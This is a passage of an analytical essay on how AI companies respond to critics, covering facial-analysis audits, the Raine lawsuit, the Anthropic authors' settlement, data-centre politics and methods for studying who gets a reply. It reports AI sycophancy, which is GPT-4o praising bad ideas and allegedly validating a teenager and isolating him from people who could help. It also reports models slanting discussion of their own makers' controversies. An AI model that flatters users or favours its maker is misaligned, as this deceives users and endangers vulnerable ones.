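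But the code is not a clear case of distraction either. The companies argued that the drafts went beyond the scope of the Act, not that extinction mattered more than discrimination. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which warns about extinction, joined the critics and said the Commission's approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Concern about very powerful models may have had an indirect effect, because it helps explain why lawmakers tied systemic risk to advanced capabilities. Google and Microsoft could then use that definition to argue for weaker rules on discrimination, whatever they thought about extinction.

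## How critics who were ignored obtained an answer

Google and Microsoft could directly tell the people drafting Europe's code of practice what they wanted on discrimination. Critics without that access have still got answers from AI companies by publishing measurements, going to court or pressuring politicians.

### Naming companies in an audit

Joy Buolamwini was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2017 she tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph.

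The usual collections of test photographs could hide such failures. According to Quartz, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the images in one collection. If a program misclassified 35% of those women but only 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate would be about 2.5%, which would look excellent. Buolamwini therefore assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

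They had sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publishing it. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days, and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, after 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates for the groups each program handled worst and best.

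| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies improved greatly, but Amazon and Kairos weren't tested in 2017, so nobody can tell whether they were improving just as fast. IBM also said it had been working on the problem for nine months before the study came out. Still, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, so it probably influenced at least the timing.

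Companies' public statements were a poor guide to their error rates. The head of Kairos responded warmly to the first study, but his company's program still misjudged 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Megvii said very little, at least in English, but reduced its gap by 30 percentage points.

Amazon did the reverse of Megvii. Buolamwini said she sent it preliminary results seven months before the second study appeared and heard nothing back, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*. Once newspapers covered the study in January 2019, Amazon answered within a day. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, the executive Matt Wood called the paper misleading. He objected that it tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which matches one face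 against others. He also said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not disclosed their confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user discards a result. Amazon's own test on 12,000 images had found no significant difference between ethnic groups.

Wood was right that a program's mistakes about gender are not a measure of how often it would match the wrong suspect. But Amazon sold both products, and the researchers had tested one of them. Error rates also depend on the confidence threshold. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women by counting only results above 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found 17%. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who never sets a threshold will get an error rate closer to 17%. Later in 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, ran its own tests of facial recognition.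 In one-to-one matching, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Amazon's program was not among the 189 tested, so its customers had to rely on Amazon's assurances.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) reported in *Saving Face* that by October 2019 Amazon's gap on gender had fallen to half a percentage point on a new set of celebrity photographs. Microsoft's gap was a quarter of a point, while Clarifai, which no earlier audit had examined, had a gap of 19 points. Because the photographs were new, Amazon and Microsoft could not have achieved these results merely by tuning their programs to the old ones. But when the same programs guessed people's ages, both companies had gaps of about 29 points. They seem to have fixed the problem over which researchers had embarrassed them without fixing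 a similar one.

Raji and colleagues also worried that an audit can make a harmful product look respectable. Software that sorts everyone into men and women may harm transgender people even when it meets its makers' standard of accuracy. Civil rights groups had a related objection to police use of facial recognition, since more accurate software can make surveillance more effective.

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon answered that objection in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. IBM left the facial recognition market, and the other two stopped selling the technology to American police. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021). The audits had given campaigners evidence to cite, but the companies acted just after the protests began.

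After the pause, Amazon remained interested in facial recognition, and police continued to use other companies' products. In 2025 Amazon added facial recognition to its Ring doorbells. Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that doorbell owners can choose whether to use the feature but passersby cannot. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match, and let a wrongly jailed man's suit against a detective proceed (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

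### Sycophancy and the Raine lawsuit

Researchers inside AI companies had studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, well before anyone sued over it. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, who later resigned from Anthropic, and his colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to training. People comparing two answers often prefer the one that agrees with them, so training a model on their ratings teaches it to agree.

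OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy among its release checks in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI acted on this public ridicule much faster than on published research, which had not produced a change in well over a year, but withdrawing an update is also much easier than redesigning a product.

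Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before that update. His parents sued OpenAI in August over the version of GPT-4o it had sold since May 2024. They alleged that OpenAI knew the model's memory, imitation of empathy and "sycophantic level of validation" would endanger vulnerable users, but launched it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. They asked the court to make OpenAI check users' ages, refuse to answer questions about self-harm methods and warn users about psychological dependency (Carrier Management, 2025). They also alleged that the chatbot formed a bond with Adam that separated him from the people who could have helped him (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

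The Raines also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but had not ended them, according to Fortune (2025). Before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations (eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). One reason for the policy is that ending a conversation could leave a desperate person alone, but it is harder to defend if the chatbot also discourages the person from confiding in anyone else, as the Raines say it did.

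OpenAI responded on the day the family sued. It offered its sympathy and published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September. In October it set up its well-being council and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Emotional reliance means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

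OpenAI conceded much less in court. In its November answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had not caused his death (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed "misuse" and "unauthorized use". LexisNexis notes that OpenAI did not publicise the filing but issued a more sympathetic statement on its blog. A defendant has reason to deny causing a death even while it repairs the product, so neither the denial nor the repairs show what OpenAI's managers believed.

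The changes had other causes besides the lawsuit. OpenAI had studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT with MIT researchers before the Raines sued, and in April it had promised to continue such work when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Another family had already sued Character.AI and Google over the death of a 14-year-old. But OpenAI's announcements came so quickly after August that the suit probably led it to make what had been a research interest a requirement for its products.

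The new test measures part of what the Raines objected to. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment each week, which would have been roughly 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. It said an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. By measuring dependency, OpenAI treats it as a serious harm, but the figures cannot settle the family's accusation that the company put engagement before safety. That accusation concerns managers' decisions, and a model could pass the test while the company still rewarded its staff for increasing the time people spend chatting.

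Litigation also continued after the changes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

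### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Writers had a simpler injury to prove. Three authors sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024, alleging that it had used pirated copies of their books to train Claude. They also objected to the training itself, which they had not permitted.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought but could not build a library from pirated ones (JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). In July he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright holders, and about six weeks later Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

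The size of the possible damages helps to explain why. American law sets damages of at least $750 per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion. A court might well have reduced an award near the top of that range, but few companies would want to rely on that. Before the judge certified the class, Anthropic faced only three authors, and the possible damages for their books were far smaller.

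A new judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Copyright holders had claimed for 91% of the listed works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that each work would bring in about $3,127 after legal costs. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally have to split this equally with their publishers. Bloomsbury expected about $21 million. Many authors get nothing because nobody registered their copyright in time. Several parties appealed in August, including one class member who objected to that exclusion.

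The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Authors give up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Claude writes, anything Anthropic does later and books not on the list, as Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains. Anthropic says it did not use the pirated collections to train any model it has released commercially.

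The settlement therefore compensates authors for piracy but does not change Alsup's ruling on training without consent, which favours the companies and does not bind other judges. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, so its move away from pirated copies was not entirely a response to them. The settlement also gives a writer no way to stop a company from buying a second-hand copy of her novel and training on it.

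### Data centres and the 2026 elections

People living near a proposed data centre usually want to know what it will do to their electricity bills, water supply and surroundings. In 2025 AI companies instead published figures for individual queries. In June Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, about what an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water. In August Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

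These figures help rebut the exaggerated claim that every chatbot question wastes a bottle of water. The research group Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query, so Altman's number is plausible. But he did not explain what he counted or what he meant by an average query. Google published its method, which includes idle machines and the overhead of running the building. Both companies left out the energy used to train models. Google's figure also excludes images and video, and its water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. A median can also hide the heaviest use, since a few long tasks by AI agents may consume more energy than thousands of short questions.

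Even an exact figure for the energy used per query would be of little help to a town. In July 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 35 megawatts. By then, companies were planning single sites of 1,000 megawatts or more. The difference goes to training, other products and expected growth, all of which the local grid has to supply however little energy each query uses.

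Residents had more success when elected officials controlled permission to build. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre project in August 2025 after crowded public meetings. In October, Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback. In November, Georgia's voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices after a campaign about rising bills.

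In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, and to replenish more water than it used. This addressed the residents' complaint much better than a figure for resource use per query. Whether bills stay down depends on the rates regulators approve, and the promise about money does not address objections to noise or the loss of farmland.

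In the November 2026 congressional elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The publication Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the clearest evidence that electoral pressure changes companies' behaviour still comes from local disputes.

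### Who defined the harm

Critics and courts sometimes narrowed a criticism before companies answered it. Buolamwini and Gebru chose to measure errors in guessing gender, and the companies reduced those errors. Judge Alsup separated piracy from training in the case against Anthropic. Measurement and litigation both require critics to make a broad objection specific enough for an outsider to check, and a company can satisfy the specific version without conceding the broad one. Google's dispute with Gebru over "Stochastic Parrots" involved no test of this kind that either side could pass.

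The figures for electricity use per query are the clearest case of a company substituting its own measure. Altman and Google published them voluntarily, without a request from any council. By contrast, Microsoft spoke about bills after residents had shown they could stop construction. This suggests that a company is more likely to accept its critics' definition of a harm when the critics, or officials who answer to them, can withhold something it needs.

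Each route also requires something that some critics lack. An auditor needs a product she can test from outside, such as the publicly sold programs Buolamwini tested. The authors needed registered copyrights and a judge willing to combine their claims, and the opponents of data centres needed a local vote. Kenyan data workers, for example, are bound by non-disclosure agreements and cannot vote in Tucson or Georgia.

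## How to tell fair filtering from self-serving selection

Critics who cannot sue a company, test its product or vote on its building plans depend on its willingness to answer them. But no company can answer everyone. If 1,000 criticisms arrive in a month and the staff have time to reply properly to 100, they will leave 900 unanswered whatever their motives. Whether those refusals are reasonable depends on how the staff choose which criticisms to answer.

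A company can easily defend some reasons for not answering a critic. It may have already answered the criticism publicly, or the evidence may be as weak as the evidence that genetically modified food was poisonous. The critic may not identify any product, decision or event for staff to look into, even when asked. A reply might expose a user's private data or help someone build a weapon. Others, such as university researchers, may be able to answer equally well, unless the facts are only in the company's own records.

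Staff who apply these rules honestly will still make mistakes, but the company could estimate how many. Suppose it picks 50 of the 900 unanswered criticisms at random and asks outside specialists which ones deserved a reply. If they name five, the company probably ignored roughly 90 such criticisms that month, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

### Longino's four conditions

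The philosopher Helen Longino sets a more demanding standard. She argues that data never support only one theory, because scientists need background assumptions to connect data to theories. For example, an engineer who sees a model refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests may conclude that it is safe because they assume that people who want to misuse it will ask once and give up. Colleagues who share that assumption may never notice it. Longino therefore thinks the only check on such assumptions is criticism from other people, including people in other communities.

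The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) lists her four conditions for this criticism to work. There must be venues where people can criticise each other. The community must show uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. It must have public standards, so that critics know how others will judge their arguments. Its members must also have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Every perspective is initially presumed able to contribute, but people can lose their equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism of their views. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* describes the last condition as equality among the "qualified", so competence matters too.

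Competence depends on the subject. A data worker in Kenya may be unable to assess a training method but is better qualified than an engineer to describe her working conditions. A company that ignores her on both subjects because she lacks a technical degree is not applying Longino's condition.

AI companies seem to have trouble with the first condition. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%, and companies did particularly badly on helping outsiders report problems.

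Longino was writing about scientific communities, and a company's staff are at most part of one. A company can reasonably leave some debates to universities. But when it asks governments to rely on its scientific judgement of its own models, it claims the authority of a scientific community and should accept some of the obligations that come with that authority.

### When dissent deserves no reply

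Longino's conditions do not require anyone to keep answering the same bad objection forever. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent impedes research. Their main case is the "hockey stick" graph by Michael Mann and his colleagues, which showed temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Two critics claimed to have invalidated it, but they had used an incorrect version of the data. Climate scientists quickly dismissed this objection and a later one about statistics. In 2005 a congressman still demanded Mann's computer code, funding sources and research history, and Mann had to get legal advice. Such attacks waste scientists' time and may frighten others into understating their results.

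Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all of them hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

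One of their examples is bisphenol A, a chemical that scientists suspect of causing harm because it resembles oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies tested it on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made them less likely to find harm. If the studies were wrong, the public would bear most of the consequences.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that nobody has found criteria that reliably separate bad dissent from good. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS are a clear case of bad dissent, but they don't meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition because their claims hurt the companies that sell AIDS drugs. This makes the four conditions less useful but doesn't refute them, since Biddle and Leuschner offered them as sufficient rather than necessary. A deeper problem with the second condition is that scientists often disagree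 about whether anyone has broken a standard, since one group may see a signal where another sees noise. Anyone who applies the condition in such a dispute has already taken a side.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. They prefer to address the reasons people distrust scientific institutions. Nash (2018) replies in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* that leaving bad dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous. Aird (2025) argues in *On the Perils of Engaging* that even a polite debate carries risks for the people watching. They might, for instance, take a reply as a sign that the objection was respectable.

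Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, still tries to identify inappropriate dissent, but with different criteria. He would reject dissent if it came from a politically illegitimate process, spread the risks of error unfairly, or used standards of evidence that nearly ruled out some results in advance. His example of the last fault is an industry researcher who fed ladybirds maize modified to kill rootworms. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds were dead. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe.

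Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, thinks such criteria work for flagrant cases but that people will disagree about how to apply them to harder ones. He suggests identifying the value judgements behind the disagreement. An AI company could follow this advice by telling a critic, "We accept your figures but think the benefits justify the risk." The critic would then know that the dispute is about whether the risk is worth taking.

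AI companies can't easily use this literature to dismiss their critics. Biddle and Leuschner's third condition concerns research that protects producers, whereas most critics of AI companies say that a product is more dangerous than its maker admits. Some subjects, such as loss of control, also have no settled consensus to dissent from. A company's own reassuring research is more likely to meet the four conditions, though its financial interest would not be enough to condemn it. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017) argues that such interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for harmful dissent, and that skewed science and effective publicity are essential to it. By the same argument, a company can't dismiss critics just because it finds their funding suspicious.

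### A study of who gets an answer

Researchers could use mostly public records to study which critics AI companies answer. They would fix a list of sources before looking at any replies. For five companies over one year, the list might include court complaints, papers from three conferences, reports from twenty campaign groups, and open letters from unions and employees. They would draw a random sample from each source and count each distinct claim as one criticism, so a letter with five objections would count as five.

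For each criticism, researchers would record who made it, its topic, the evidence for it, the remedy it asks for and roughly what that remedy would cost. They would also record the size of the critic's audience before any reply. The people rating the evidence should not know who the critic was or whether the company answered. Otherwise they might rate a criticism as weak just because the company ignored it.

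Language models could sort thousands of documents cheaply, but they may not be neutral. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories about AI companies. It found strong evidence that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies', but no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Researchers should therefore not rely on Claude to rate criticisms of Anthropic, and should check any model's ratings against human ratings.

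They would then search for replies to each criticism with the same effort and over the same period. A simple scheme could sort the results into silence, denial, reasoned rebuttal, partial agreement and full agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) similarly distinguishes actively rejecting responsibility from delaying or not responding.

Researchers can easily mistake a reply they missed for no reply at all. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) had a second person check every case. The checkers disagreed with the original coding in 12 cases, mainly because they had found further sources. Companies could also help correct the record, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, contacted 178 companies for this purpose.

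The researchers would need to record uptake separately, perhaps a year later, based on product changes, new policies and repeated tests. They would also need to check whether the company began the change before the criticism. Companies have a reason to reply even if they intend to change nothing. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) cites earlier findings that almost any response to a consumer complaint serves a company better than silence, because onlookers see a response as a sign of respect.

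### Why famous disputes mislead

A company's reply can make a dispute famous, so studying only well-known disputes can mislead, though it would be much quicker. Suppose that insiders (people who work for a company or have access to its records) and outsiders each make 100 criticisms. The company answers 50 from insiders and 20 from outsiders. Newspapers report every criticism that gets an answer, but only one in ten of the rest.

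Readers will then hear of 55 criticisms from insiders, of which the company answered 50 (91%), and 28 from outsiders, of which it answered 20 (71%). The company actually answers insiders two and a half times as often as outsiders, and readers won't hear of most of the outsiders it ignored. From the criticisms they do hear of, the company will appear to answer nearly everyone and to treat the two groups fairly similarly.

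### A gap that testability explains

The difference between 50 and 20 could arise without favouritism. Suppose 80 of the insiders' criticisms were testable but only 20 of the outsiders' were. A company that answered 60% of testable criticisms and 10% of the others, whoever made them, would still answer 50 from insiders and 20 from outsiders.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Testable criticisms | 80 | 20 |
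| Answered (60%) | 48 | 12 |
| Other criticisms | 20 | 80 |
| Answered (10%) | 2 | 8 |
| Total answered | 50 | 20 |

The gap of 30 disappears when we compare criticisms of the same kind. An outsider with a testable criticism is as likely to get a reply as an insider with one. Statisticians call this comparison adjusting for testability, and a company could cite the result as proof that it cares only about the quality of an argument.

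Real data would be less clear. If the company answered 12 of 20 testable criticisms from outsiders, its underlying response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A study would need many more such criticisms to rule out a moderate bias.

### Why adjusting for testability can hide the selection

Restricting the comparison to testable criticisms is fair only if the company's own choices don't affect testability. If insiders made more testable criticisms because they were more careful, the company would be rewarding care. But they may have made them because the company gave them access to its records. That access provided the evidence that made their criticisms testable, and testable criticisms get replies. In that case, the restriction removes the effect of the company's decision to grant access, which is the decision under investigation.

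Suppose that 60 of the outsiders' 80 other criticisms would have been testable if they had seen the same records as the insiders. With access, they would have made 80 testable criticisms and 20 others, and the company would have answered 50. Lack of access therefore accounts for the entire gap of 30 replies. The staff who answered the letters treated both groups alike, but the company favored the insiders by giving only them access to the records.

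*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how people raised concerns that an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, was unfair. DUO gave outside auditors the data and documentation they needed, and their audits showed that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect. Without those records, the concerns could have looked like untestable complaints.

Equal reply rates can hide unequal treatment in another way. Outsiders who make a testable criticism without access are probably unusually skilled or persistent. If the company answers them only as often as it answers average insiders, it may be holding outsiders to a higher standard.

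A company may have good reasons not to open its records to everyone, such as protecting users' privacy or keeping dangerous information secret, and evaluators may need access that campaigners do not. A study should therefore report the gap before and after adjusting for testability, and examine separately who asked for access and who got it.

Some objections could not be tested even with complete access, such as the question of why engineers should decide what counts as fair. A rule of answering only testable criticisms would formally treat all critics alike but exclude these objections, and a company might adopt the rule to exclude them.

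### Observations that would separate the explanations

| What researchers could compare | Expected under fair filtering | Expected under self-serving selection |
|---|---|---|
| Equally supported criticisms with cheap and costly remedies | Similar reply rates | More replies when the remedy is cheap |
| Weak claims that suit the company and weak claims that do not | The company sets both aside | The company accepts or repeats the ones that suit it |
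| Equally competent applicants for access, with different topics | Similar success rates | Applicants with unwelcome topics fail more often |
| Outsiders' criticisms before and after they get access | Replies increase as the evidence improves | Replies stay rare, or the company finds a new objection |
| Independent ratings of the criticisms that got no answer | Mostly weak | Many strong ones, especially about costly subjects |

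A particularly useful test is to compare how a company handles criticisms that carry similar legal risks but whose remedies differ in cost. A sensible company will demand better evidence before cancelling a product than before correcting a web page, so cost can justify acting on some criticisms and not others. It's a much weaker reason for replying to only some of them, since explaining a refusal takes about the same effort either way.

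An experiment could isolate how the critic's identity affects a company's replies. When an insider and an outsider have found the same flaw, they could toss a coin to decide who reports it. Over many pairs, any difference in replies would come from the company's view of the sender, because the criticism would be identical. Finding enough pairs would be difficult, and the company would have to be unaware of the arrangement.

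### What existing studies have not measured

The largest relevant collection is the AI Incident Database, which gathers press reports of harm involving AI. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed its 962 incidents and found tagged responses to 48, or 5%. This figure is not a response rate, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and journalists never reported many incidents. The database also records harmful events, whereas many criticisms concern events that have not happened or a company's general conduct. Even so, Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users.

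Pi and colleagues studied criticism more directly and identified six kinds of response, including denying harm, avoiding scrutiny and making strategic concessions. But they chose well-documented, high-impact disputes and left out scholarly critiques, so their cases cannot show how often companies stay silent or how they treat academics. *Unmitigated?* started from a list of the largest companies instead of famous disputes, but it measured what those companies disclose rather than whom they answer. Its list also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

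None of these three studies compared how often equally well-supported criticisms from insiders and outsiders got replies, or recorded which critics were refused access.
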